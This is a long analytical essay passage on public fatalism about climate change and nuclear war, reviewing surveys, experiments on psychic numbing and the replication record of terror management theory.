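In July 2025, the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. Soon afterwards, Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reported a survey of 1,431 Canadians that tested how many agreed. Only 11 to 12 percent were doomers, meaning they thought climate action no longer mattered, but respondents estimated the share of doomers in the population at 42 percent.

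Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for a shared mistake about what most other people believe. It can arise when people do not talk about a subject, or when those who talk about it most are unrepresentative. Both may be true of climate change. In the American survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 44 percent said they never discussed global warming with family or friends. In Canada, doomism was more common among heavy users of social media, and up to 37 percent of users of the social network Bluesky called themselves doomers, though that figure is rough because a survey of this size probably included few of them. Suzuki's interview may also have had some effect, since 18 percent of Canadians remembered the headline and over half of those had discussed it with others.

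Part of the error may come from how people estimate proportions on any subject. People who have no idea how common something is tend to guess near the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. This could account for some of the gap between 12 and 42 percent. It could also help explain why 61 percent of Americans underestimated how many others worried about global warming, since the true figure was 64 percent.

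But it does not explain another result from Canada. Re.Climate's *Public Opinion Summary 2026 Webinar Presentation* (2026) reports that 42 percent of Canadians think about climate change more than once a week, but that Canadians believe only 26 percent of their neighbours do. Guessing towards the middle would have produced an estimate above 42 percent. Canadians therefore seem to be really mistaken about how much other people care.

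Such a mistake could discourage people who are not fatalists themselves. In the earlier example of a valley below ten dams, each dam has a 50 percent chance of failing unless its town repairs it. If a town thinks that each of the other nine has an 88 percent chance of making repairs, which matches the share of Canadians who are not doomers, it can expect its own repairs to lower the risk of a flood by about 29 percentage points. If it puts that chance at 58 percent, the share implied by Canadians' guesses, it can expect a reduction of only about 6 points. The town may then decide not to pay for repairs, and its neighbours will take this as a sign that they were right to be pessimistic.

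The effect should be strongest where success requires many people to act at once, as when a law needs a majority, and weaker where each contribution helps on its own. For example, cutting a tonne of carbon emissions reduces warming slightly even if nobody else cuts anything.

Re.Climate's *Unpacking Canadians’ Contradictory Beliefs About Climate Change, Pipelines and Renewables* says that feeling alone in their concern has helped lead Canadians to adopt doomism as a way to cope. The gap between how many doomers people think there are and how many there really are is consistent with this but does not show it, because the gap could also come from doomers assuming that others think as they do. Correcting people's guesses might not make everyone act, either. In the experiment with screams at Nottingham, almost as many participants resisted other people's ignorance as followed it. To test whether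 the correction changes behavior, researchers would have to tell a random group of people how few doomers there are, then measure what those people do.

### Whether doomism reduces action

*I have no future* calls doomism dangerous because it produces despair that undermines action. This seems plausible, but researchers have little direct evidence of how much action doomism prevents, and Ross ends by calling for research on this.

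People who do not want to act may find doomism convenient. In Nautilus' *You’re more of a climate skeptic than you think*, Adam Aron, who runs a climate psychology laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, calls "it's too late" a self-serving excuse. Researchers could test this by making action cheaper. People who use doomism as an excuse should then need it less and express it less often, while sincere doomers should not change their minds.

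Experiments avoid this problem by changing the belief directly. In *A fight against all odds*, researchers gave British residents fictitious news articles that presented climate protests as either effective or ineffective, and protesters' risk of repression as either high or low. The articles changed participants' beliefs about both, but did not directly change their willingness to take part in climate action. The researchers did find indirect effects, in which believing that protest works was associated with other motives for action.

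This is weak evidence against an effect. The two experiments had 443 participants in total, so each would have had about 110 people reading that protest works and about 110 reading that it doesn't. Experiments with groups of that size can easily fail to detect a difference of *d* = 0.2. The indirect effects are also less certain than a direct one would be, because the researchers did not randomise the other motives. A person who learns that protests fail may still think that elections or new technology will succeed, so the articles probably did not make anyone fatalistic.

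Gloomy messages about the climate may also affect some kinds of action more than others. In a study that Scientific American describes, such messages reduced people's effort on a task that paid for planting trees but did not change their support for climate policy.

Some people despair but remain active. *How Western Buddhist climate activists negotiate climate emotions* reports interviews in which most of the activists described despair, hopelessness, disappointment or paralysis. Many had accepted that a large-scale collapse of society and nature was inevitable. Some coped by concentrating on what they could do themselves, however little, and some had turned to preparing for the collapse instead of trying to prevent it. A few felt paralysed because they badly wanted to change things but did not know how.

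Despair also appears among ordinary protesters. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement* (De Moor, 2022) analysed a survey of 2,344 people at the Global Climate Strike in September 2019, in 13 cities in Europe, Australia and the United States. Just under half wanted governments to put preventing climate change ahead of adapting to it. Almost everyone else gave the two equal weight, and these people had less hope that climate policies would work, though they still came to the protest. They were also more reluctant to put climate action ahead of economic growth or social security, so they may have wanted less from governments as well as expecting less.

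Interviews with activists and surveys of protesters show that people can lose hope and keep acting, but not how often this happens, because these studies leave out people whose despair led them to stay at home. If nine out of ten hopeless people gave up, a survey at a protest would reach only those who hadn't.

Many of these activists are not complete fatalists either. Someone who thinks that collapse is inevitable has lost response efficacy for preventing it, but may still believe that a village can prepare for it or that people can limit the damage. "Is it too late?" is therefore a poor question to ask activists unless it specifies what it might be too late to do.

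In *Adaptive regulation of effort*, a master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, Han (2026) treats hopelessness as a barrier to environmental action and asks whether "secondary control" can offset it. Secondary control means adjusting one's own thinking to a situation that is hard to change, for example by accepting it. Han's first study surveyed 289 Canadian adults.

Han concludes that these strategies help people stay committed to the environment while dropping actions that are too demanding to keep up. This would explain some of the disagreement about doomism. Someone who stops going to weekly meetings but still votes and donates is doing less but has not given up, and could count as evidence for either side depending on what a researcher measures.

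### Blaming human nature

Some explanations of why people ignore climate change could themselves make readers fatalistic. The Lowy Institute's *Psychology behind climate policy paralysis* lists biases such as conformity and the tendency to discount distant harms, and says that "our brains are wired to ignore the climate issue". A reader could conclude that the cause of the problem is out of human hands even though humans are causing it. On Billet's scale, this reader would accept a human cause but feel no control over it. The article does not draw this conclusion, and adds that the same psychology can help people make progress.

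*Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change* argues that this kind of explanation ignores how much people and societies differ, oversimplifies psychological research, blames individuals for what institutions do, and gives people a rationalization for doing nothing. The point about differences is the most damaging. All humans share an evolved nature, so that nature alone can't explain why one country cuts its emissions and another does not. It could still help explain why action is slow almost everywhere.

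Varella et al. (2025) argue that humans have universal, evolved tendencies, but that these neither justify inaction nor make a sustainable society unattainable. They think a correct understanding of these tendencies would help people design policies that work. For example, governments can tax soft drinks even though people have a strong taste for sugar.

*Wired to fail?* describes a large experiment, planned for spring 2026, to test whether attributing climate inaction to human evolution discourages people. Participants read one of three texts, chosen at random. One gives this explanation, another describes successful campaigns for climate action, and the third is about something unrelated. The researchers then measure climate fatalism, belief in collective efficacy, support for climate policies and what participants intend to do. They do not appear to have published any results yet.

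The unrelated text is essential because only a comparison with it can show that the evolutionary explanation increases fatalism. If people who read about evolution were more fatalistic than people who read about successful campaigns, the difference might exist only because reading about the campaigns reduced fatalism. Even then, a short text might change what people say for a few minutes without changing what they do, and many participants will have heard the explanation before, which would make any further effect harder to detect.

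## How people have lived with the threat of nuclear war

Researchers have asked Americans about nuclear war since 1945, much longer than they have asked anyone about climate change. By the early 1980s, most people expected to die if a nuclear war broke out, yet few did anything to prevent one. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed this calm to psychic numbing, a loss of emotional response to a danger too large or too constant to feel.

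### Two kinds of numbing

Lifton developed the idea in the 1960s from interviews with survivors of Hiroshima. Many said they had seen clearly what was happening around them but soon stopped feeling anything. Lifton (2025) says this numbness alternated with severe anxiety. He came to believe that people who had never seen a nuclear explosion protected themselves in a similar way. The American authorities once employed psychiatrists and theologians to make the public less afraid of nuclear weapons, but Lifton said in Columbia University's interview *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that people would have gone numb without their help.

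Lifton's claim about numbing is hard to test, because a person who reports no worry may be suppressing fear or may not feel any. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1991 attempt to measure numbing, in which respondents reported whether they considered nuclear war a critical issue, tried to learn about it, talked about it or blocked their feelings about it. Only the last is numbing in Lifton's sense. Someone preoccupied with a sick parent could answer no to the other three without suppressing any fear of nuclear war.

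The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, means something different by psychic numbing. In his account, people are not defending themselves against a painful feeling. The feeling never arises, because emotions respond to numbers much as eyes respond to light. The perceived strength of a stimulus of size *N* is roughly

*N*ᵝ

where *β* is usually less than 1. Some studies of brightness put *β* at 0.5, so a light must be four times as strong to look twice as bright. If the same exponent applied to deaths, 2 million deaths would feel about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, although 20 times as many people would have died. Saving one life would bring 1 unit of feeling if nobody else were in danger, but only 0.05 units if a hundred others were.

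Slovic thinks that compassion sometimes falls as the number of victims rises. He cites experiments by Kogut and Ritov in which Israelis could donate to treat one sick child or a group of eight. They gave much more for a single child, though the total needed was the same. But when other participants had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the remaining seven, 69 percent chose the seven, so people evidently know that more lives matter more and act on that knowledge when they can compare the options.

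The evidence for the flattening curve is mixed. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. That looks like numbing, but participants may also have reasoned that saving lives is easier when more people are ill. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two other experiments from the same paper with 4,799 people. One produced numbing again in both attempts, but the other produced the opposite result in all three, with people preferring to save a fixed number of lives from the larger group.

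*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) applies Slovic's idea to nuclear weapons. It describes an experiment in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was expected to win on the ground. They then chose between continuing to fight and ending the war sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent in the group told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent in the group told it would kill 2 million.

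The researchers then offered the second group both strikes. Only 5.1 percent still chose the larger one, but total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, because many people who had rejected the larger strike accepted the smaller. One respondent called it "kind of like a bargain." Comparing the two strikes made people more sensitive to the number of deaths and more willing to use a nuclear weapon.

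Numbing does not explain all of this insensitivity, because someone who opposes every nuclear strike on principle gives the same answer whatever the death toll. The death toll also affected support more when more American soldiers were at risk. With 40,000 soldiers' lives at stake, 50 percent supported the smaller strike and 35.9 percent the larger.

More importantly, Slovic's account is about the deaths of other people. It may help explain why someone can contemplate the destruction of a distant city, but not why people would be calm about their own death, which is only one death and the one they have most reason to fear.

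### What Americans expected and what they did

The social psychologist Susan Fiske brought together more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of American adults, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She developed its argument in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a review for psychologists.

Most people thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. Respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance over a lifetime at about one in three, and those in a Chicago survey put it at about one in two. The share of people who rated their own chances of surviving as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the military could at least prevent heavy damage, but by the 1980s people no longer believed this.

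When interviewers asked Americans what a nuclear war would be like, they mostly gave general answers such as "utter destruction". They spoke more about ruined buildings than about injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely about human suffering. Americans at least had a real event to picture, unlike people warned about an AI catastrophe.

People said they felt fear and sadness when asked about nuclear war, but they seldom thought or worried about it. About 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers. Most never wrote to a representative, signed a petition, or joined or gave money to a group working on the issue.

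Fiske compared these ordinary citizens with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food.

| | Ordinary citizens | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens help prevent nuclear war? | doubt it | yes | no |
| Could they survive one? | probably not | no | yes |
| How much do they think about it? | seldom | several minutes a day | probably often |
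| How worried are they? | a little | more than most, in some studies | not very |

Activists differed from other people mainly in how much they thought about nuclear war and in their belief that citizens could help prevent it. Their opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than average. They also had more support from friends and family, and some studies found them less hopeless than other people, though more anxious and angry. Survivalists had a different form of efficacy. They were fatalistic about the war but believed they could affect their own chances of survival, so they prepared for it.

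These comparisons cannot show that efficacy and attention turn people into activists. Joining a group gives people reasons to think about nuclear war every day, and working with others may lead them to believe that citizens have influence. Many of the studies were also small, local or limited to students.

### Numb, fatalistic or busy

Fiske compared the public to a friend of hers who had cancer and about a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend rarely worried, joined no organisations and carried on with her life. Some people called this behaviour brave and others called it denial.

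If most people were numb in Lifton's sense, they would have had strong feelings that they kept out of mind. Some therapists found deep fear of nuclear war in their patients, but people who see a therapist are not typical, especially if they choose one known as a peace activist. Fiske also warned that alarmed psychologists might assume everyone else was secretly alarmed too. Lifton's theory remains possible, but the surveys provide little support for it.

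General fatalism also fits the evidence poorly. About three-quarters of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought war was equally likely with or without one. Some people were fatalists, however. A survey of attitudes to the nuclear threat identified a group who thought nuclear war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and who meant to do good in the meantime. They reported little anxiety, so an interviewer could easily have mistaken their fatalism for numbness.

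Most people doubted that citizens could make a difference. This can be a sound judgement about one person's small influence, as in the earlier example of the letter about a treaty. Fiske pointed out that experts disagreed about whether even public opinion as a whole affected foreign policy, and that inaction was not irrational if activism would achieve nothing.

Most Americans do little about any political issue beyond voting, if they vote at all, so their inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation. People also had other things on their minds and doubted their own influence. These reasons explain the inaction at least as well as numbness does, and require fewer assumptions about feelings nobody has observed. If this explanation is right, drawing attention to nuclear war should have made people think and worry about it more, but not made them much more active unless it also changed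 what they thought they could achieve.

### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched, according to the Reagan Foundation. They had heard for weeks how upsetting it would be, so the large audience is some evidence that most people did not avoid the subject. But the film was also free, widely discussed entertainment, and viewers did not have to seek out information on their own.

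Adams, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys just before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, on the same evening. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks beforehand and again afterwards. Surveys a few hours apart leave little time for other news to affect the answers, but they miss changes that the publicity had already caused. Starting two weeks earlier captures more of those changes but gives other events more time to affect the answers.

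Fiske summarised these and other studies of the film:

| What researchers measured | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | rose among viewers and non-viewers, then faded after several weeks |
| Expectations of survival and recovery | became bleaker |
| Worry | rose in some studies, for at least two weeks |
| Hopelessness | rose among viewers and non-viewers |
| Belief in one's own political influence | no change |
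| Views on arms control and defence spending | no change |
| Action | some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information |

The White House, Congress and the newspapers did not receive a flood of letters or calls. A study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found a similar result in 1970. The film made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on policy.

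This is what one would expect if attention and efficacy both matter. The film gave people concrete images and made them think about the danger, but showed them nothing they could do about it, so lack of feeling was not the only obstacle to action. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that activists' frightening tactics had numbed many people, and recommended appeals to anger, love, hope and action. The studies of *The Day After* give little sign of such numbing, since viewers generally thought about nuclear war more and some asked for information, but the rise in hopelessness is a better reason for concern.

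The lack of change in policy views is weaker evidence. Most people already supported a nuclear freeze, so support had limited room to grow. Researchers also could not randomly assign people to watch the film at home. Because the publicity reached nearly everyone, comparing viewers with non-viewers shows only what the film added to weeks of news coverage.

### Reagan's reaction

President Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10. He wrote in his diary that day that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983). He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Gizmodo notes that the diary mentions the film again and concludes that Reagan thought the film justified his existing policy.

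Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) gives the film more credit, as one of several events that autumn that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The others included a NATO exercise, Able Archer, that alarmed the Soviet leadership. On November 18, two days before the broadcast, the defence secretary and the country's top general also briefed Reagan. His diary shows that the film affected his mood, but not that it changed his policy, and with so much happening in a few weeks, historians cannot isolate its influence. According to Military History Now, Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so the events of that autumn may have strengthened that wish.

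### The Nuclear Freeze movement

Mass protest had begun well before the film. In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. That November, voters in eight of nine states approved resolutions calling for such a freeze, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed one by 278 votes to 149.

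A thoroughly numb public is unlikely to have produced the movement against nuclear weapons. Lifton did not think numbness was permanent. In the abstract of his article *Beyond psychic numbing*, he finds hope in an emerging public awareness that was helping the movement. That view is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because silence counts as numbness and protest as recovery from it.

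The movement is also compatible with Fiske's finding that most people did nothing. A million demonstrators were less than half a percent of the American population. The referendums drew in far more people because voting took little effort. Someone who rarely thought about nuclear war and would never attend a march could support the freeze while voting for a governor. The freeze proposal was also easy to understand, and because it applied to both superpowers, it appealed to people who opposed giving up weapons unilaterally.

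The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the nuclear freeze, but the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the antinuclear movement with pushing Reagan and other leaders towards arms control. Other scholars give more weight to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war or to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze for that class of weapon. The movement probably made negotiation more attractive to politicians, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the 1987 agreement.

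### Research since the Cold War

Psychologists largely lost interest in nuclear fear when the Cold War ended. Kause and colleagues found 256 articles on people's responses to nuclear weapons published between 1987 and January 2024, most of them near the beginning or end. Only 22 percent used samples representative of the general population, and only four studies were preregistered. Eight articles used a validated scale to measure feelings, and ten used one to measure action. Most participants were from the United States, Britain and a few other rich countries.

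Researchers in the 1980s mostly studied fear, attitudes and activism, while recent researchers more often study when people would approve of using nuclear weapons. Because of this shift, it is unclear whether people today are more fatalistic about nuclear war than Fiske's respondents were. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* reports that a researcher who wanted to study nuclear anxiety had trouble finding reliable, tested questionnaires.

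Some recent experiments bear on numbing. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a summary by the antiwar group World BEYOND War, describes research in which Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found that specific, vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to people made Americans less willing to support their use. *The Day After* was also vivid but did not change opinions about policy. The results may differ because the questions did, since people had heard arguments about the freeze for years but may never have considered an imaginary strike before a researcher described it.

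## Whether reminders of death make people turn away

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986 that people control their fear of death by defending their worldview and self-esteem. Their terror management theory is easier to test than Lifton's theory of numbing. It implies that a warning that everyone might die could make people avoid the subject or cling to their existing beliefs, and some people cite it as a reason not to talk about extinction.

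### From the fear of death to defending a worldview

The theory draws on the work of the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker. All animals struggle to survive, but humans know that they will die. This knowledge should be terrifying, yet most people are rarely terrified. The theory's explanation, as Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) describe it in *Not so terrifying after all?*, is that culture offers people a way to outlast their own deaths. Some expect an afterlife. Others gain what the theory calls "symbolic immortality" by feeling part of a nation, a faith or a body of work that will continue without them. Self-esteem matters because it reflects whether people feel they are living up to their culture's standards and so deserve to be remembered.

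While people are consciously thinking about death, they use immediate defences, such as suppressing the thought or denying that they are vulnerable. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the pandemic examples of turning off a news report about the death toll and telling oneself, "I'm not in a high risk group." Immediate defences can also be sensible steps to reduce the danger.

Later defences begin once a person has stopped thinking about death but the thought still comes to mind easily. People then become more loyal to their culture, harsher towards its critics and keener to meet its standards. These changes do not necessarily make them safer. Gerber and Anaki (2024), in *The impact of death priming on climate change denial*, cite a study of sunbathing by Routledge and others. Participants intended to use more sun lotion immediately after a reminder of death but less after a delay,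 presumably because a tan made them feel better about themselves.

The theory predicts that people will respond to a warning by defending their worldviews, which need not mean turning away. Suppose two people read that the dam above their town is cracked. One is proud of the town's engineers and may later dismiss the report as an insult to them. The other belongs to a group that campaigns for safer dams and may campaign harder. The warning would then have driven the two further apart.

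### The standard experiment

Participants in a typical study describe the emotions they feel when they think about their own death, then write what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead. A control group answers the same questions about watching television or dental pain. Dental pain is the better comparison because it is also unpleasant, so any difference between the groups is more likely to come from thinking about death.

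Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as a puzzle or a short story, to let thoughts of death fade from attention. Finally, they read an essay that praises or criticises their country and rate its author. If the theory is right, people who wrote about death should like the patriotic author more and the critic less than the control group does, a pattern researchers call worldview defence. In another version, participants set bail for a woman arrested for prostitution, and researchers treat a higher sum as a stronger defence of conventional morality.

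For many years the results looked impressive. In 2010 Burke and others pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving the reminder and responding as the theory predicts, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75, which is a large effect for a few minutes of writing. But many of the studies were small, some with as few as 17 participants. Results from small studies vary widely by chance, and if journals publish mainly those that support the theory, the average will be far too high.

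### Many Labs 4

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) had 21 American laboratories repeat a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and others, with 2,220 participants in total. They chose this experiment because they expected its result to replicate. They wanted to find out whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help, so they randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to follow a procedure developed with experts on the theory. The others had to design their own from the published article.

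Neither group of laboratories reproduced the effect. In the project's final analysis, the reminder of death raised participants' preference for the pro-American author by 0.07 on a scale much like *d*, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The project could not show whether expert advice helps, because there was no effect for the advice to strengthen.

The timing may have been a problem. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. According to a shorter account by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), also called *Many Labs 4*, at least one of the original researchers said they would not run the study then. Americans upset by the election may not have treated praise of their country as support for their own worldview. The team took steps to address this, but if an election can remove the effect, the effect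 is less useful for explaining how people respond to warnings that often arrive during political conflict.

Three supporters of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, objected that the team had not followed its registered plan. They interpreted the plan as requiring at least 80 participants from each laboratory. When they dropped the laboratories with fewer, they found a significant effect. Experts on the theory had also advised that the effect might appear only among white participants born in the United States, or only among those in this group who also identified strongly with the country.

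In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under both sets of rules. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 to 1 for "no effect" means the results were ten times as likely if the reminder did nothing as if it had an effect of roughly the expected size.

| Participants included | Number | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
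|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with usable answers | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 to 1 for no effect |
| Klein and colleagues' main analysis | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 to 1 for no effect |
| Chatard and others: seven larger laboratories with expert advice | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 to 1 for no effect |
| The same laboratories, white and US-born only | 378 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 1.1 to 1 for an effect |
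| The same, and strongly identifying with the US | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 1.3 to 1 for an effect |

The estimate rises as the rules become stricter, as the theory's supporters would expect. But the intervals also widen, and all of them include zero. In the last row, only about a tenth of the participants remain, too few to support a conclusion. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried all 45 distinct combinations of rules that either side might defend. The data favoured no effect in 43 of them, and favoured an effect by less than 2 to 1 in the other two.

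Chatard and others were right to insist that the team follow its plan, but their analysis leaves it unclear whether the effect is real. Even if a later study confirmed the effect among patriotic white Americans, that would be weak evidence of how other people respond to reminders of death.

Other replications have also failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no effect of death reminders on patriotism among 101 Norwegians in a laboratory or 784 Americans online. An earlier study had found that people reminded of death better liked an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, found no sign of this among 128 volunteers.

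Treger and colleagues planned to build on the standard effect, for example by asking whether a need to belong explains it, but they failed five times to produce it. In their first study, people who had written about death rated an anti-American author at 3.55 out of 7, while everyone else rated the author at 3.56. The researchers had not registered these studies in advance. They also recruited many participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people may write about their deaths with little feeling. The laboratory studies are less open to that objection.

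### What hundreds of earlier studies show

A few failures might not outweigh hundreds of successes, so it matters how reliable the successes are. In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen and colleagues examined 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and got conflicting results from several statistical methods meant to correct for unpublished failures. They concluded that some of the studies had detected real effects, but that these varied greatly, most studies were too small, and many individual findings were probably spurious. They advised researchers planning a replication to follow expert guidance strictly and to expect a correlation of only 0.18, about half of what Burke and others had found.

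A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.37. Past studies averaged about 28 people per group, enough to detect an effect of that size only a little over a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest 200 people per group, which would detect it about 96 percent of the time. Many Labs 4 had more than enough participants for this, and its interval for the full sample excludes 0.37. The intervals for the two smallest groups in the table do not exclude it, so the effect could still exist when studies follow expert guidance, as Chen and colleagues advise.

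Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, argues that this conclusion is much too generous. It uses a method called z-curve, which estimates how many insignificant results are missing from a literature based on the strength of the significant ones. If most published results only just reach significance, many insignificant ones have probably gone unpublished. The post estimates that only 11 percent of all the studies researchers ran would have given a significant result, with an interval from 5 to 21 percent. The low end of that interval is the rate expected if none of the effects existed.

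The blog then calculates the largest share of published successes that could be false. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 studies and 110 gave significant results. The number of false successes would be highest if every real effect was detected. About 937 studies would then have tested effects that do not exist, producing 47 false successes, while the other 63 tested real effects and all succeeded. At most 47 of the 110 successes, or 43 percent, would therefore be false. If the true rate of significant results were 21 percent, the maximum would be 20 percent, and if it were 5 percent, every success could be false.

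The blog acknowledges that although every success could be false, its analysis does not show that they all are. It also identifies 15 studies whose results are too strong to be explained by chance or selective analysis, though errors or fraud could have produced them. It reports little evidence that the remaining studies differ in power. Differences would be expected if a few large effects were hidden among many false ones, but similar power could also mean that nearly all of the studies were measuring one real, very small effect.

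The blog and Chen and colleagues mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about how to describe them. Readers cannot tell from either which of the ordinary findings are real, so a writer who wants to explain a reaction to climate change or nuclear war cannot safely rely on any single study from this literature.

Some supporters argue that death reminders strengthen whichever social norm people have in mind. On this view, a reminder might make people more generous if they have just been thinking about generosity. That could matter for public warnings, because a speaker can choose which norm to mention. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) pooled 64 results in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and found an effect of 0.34. After correcting for selective publication, they got estimates ranging from −0.36 to 0.15, so there may be no effect.

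### Whether people suppress thoughts of death

In the standard experiment, researchers often found that reminders of death had effects only after a delay. They explained this by saying that people at first suppress thoughts of death, which come back once the effort lapses. If so, thoughts of death should be harder to detect immediately after the reminder than a few minutes later.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. Students wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some then went straight to a word test, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered questions about it. In one version of the test, they filled in the missing letters in 25 words, six of which could be completed as words related to death, such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffee"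 or "coffin".

Students who had written about death completed 0.17 more death-related words on average, or about one extra word for every six people. Contrary to the theory, the effect was strongest without a delay. Among students who had written about death, those who read about the hotel before the test completed 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who took it immediately. A second test, in which participants made words from a set of letters, showed the same pattern. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a comment on the study, says that ignoring this contradiction "trends toward degenerative science."

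The experiment confirms that writing about death makes death easier to think of, which is the first step in the theory. It does not show that people defend their worldviews as a result, because Rife and colleagues did not measure attitudes to anyone's country or beliefs. Many Labs 4 did measure them and found no effect. The word test may not reveal anything special about death, since writing about any topic may make related words easier to think of. People who have just written about dental pain, for example, would probably be quicker to turn "T _ _ TH" into "tooth".

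Rife and colleagues suggest that worldview defence may be real but require stronger thoughts of death than a short writing task can produce. A real outbreak or a convincing warning of war might produce much stronger ones. This explanation would save the theory, but it is hard to square with the hundreds of studies said to support it, which mostly used the same kind of weak reminder. If the task is too weak to produce the effect, those studies' positive results need another explanation.

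The study is itself limited because all of its participants were students and took part during the first year of COVID-19, when many people in the control group may already have been thinking about death. According to another comment, *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, projects of this kind mainly show what one particular procedure produces and provide less evidence about whether the study they repeat was sound.

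### Climate change and pandemics

Few experiments have tested whether death reminders change how people respond to a large-scale danger. Gerber and Anaki had 219 American Democrats and Republicans answer true-or-false questions about death, such as whether they were very afraid to die, or similar questions about pain. Participants then completed a climate denial questionnaire, either immediately or after a five-minute word puzzle. They rated how much they agreed with claims such as that warming is natural and does not depend on humans.

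When participants answered immediately, a reminder of death made them slightly less inclined to deny climate change. Those reminded of death scored 3.37 on a denial scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.69 for those asked about pain. If the reminder had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

Gerber and Anaki predicted that after a delay, denial would rise among Republicans, for whom climate policy can seem to threaten a way of life. The evidence for this is much weaker. In their main test, the two parties' responses did not differ significantly. They then looked at Republicans alone and again found no significant pattern until they adjusted for how politically active participants said they were. After that adjustment, Republicans who waited scored 4.01 after the death questions and 3.41 after the pain questions.

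That comparison involved only 49 people. Participants also reported their political activity after the reminder, so the reminder may have changed their answers. Adjusting for something the treatment may have affected can create a difference where none exists. Gerber and Anaki describe the delayed result as preliminary, and it should carry little weight until someone replicates it with a much larger sample.

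*Mortal Motivation* (2015), in The Chronicle of Higher Education, reports critics' complaint that the theory can explain any experimental finding after the fact. Gerber and Anaki did make their predictions in advance. But the immediate defences include both denying a danger and taking sensible steps against it, so the theory could also have easily explained a rise in denial immediately after the reminder. Because it permits either response, it is of little use for predicting how the public will react to a warning.

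Most research on epidemics examines the first step, whether danger prompts thoughts of death. Arrowood et al. (2017), in *Ebola salience, death-thought accessibility, and worldview defense*, found in two experiments that reminders of Ebola during a regional outbreak made thoughts of death come to mind more easily. In the second, greater awareness of death correlated with stronger worldview defence, but this does not show that one caused the other.

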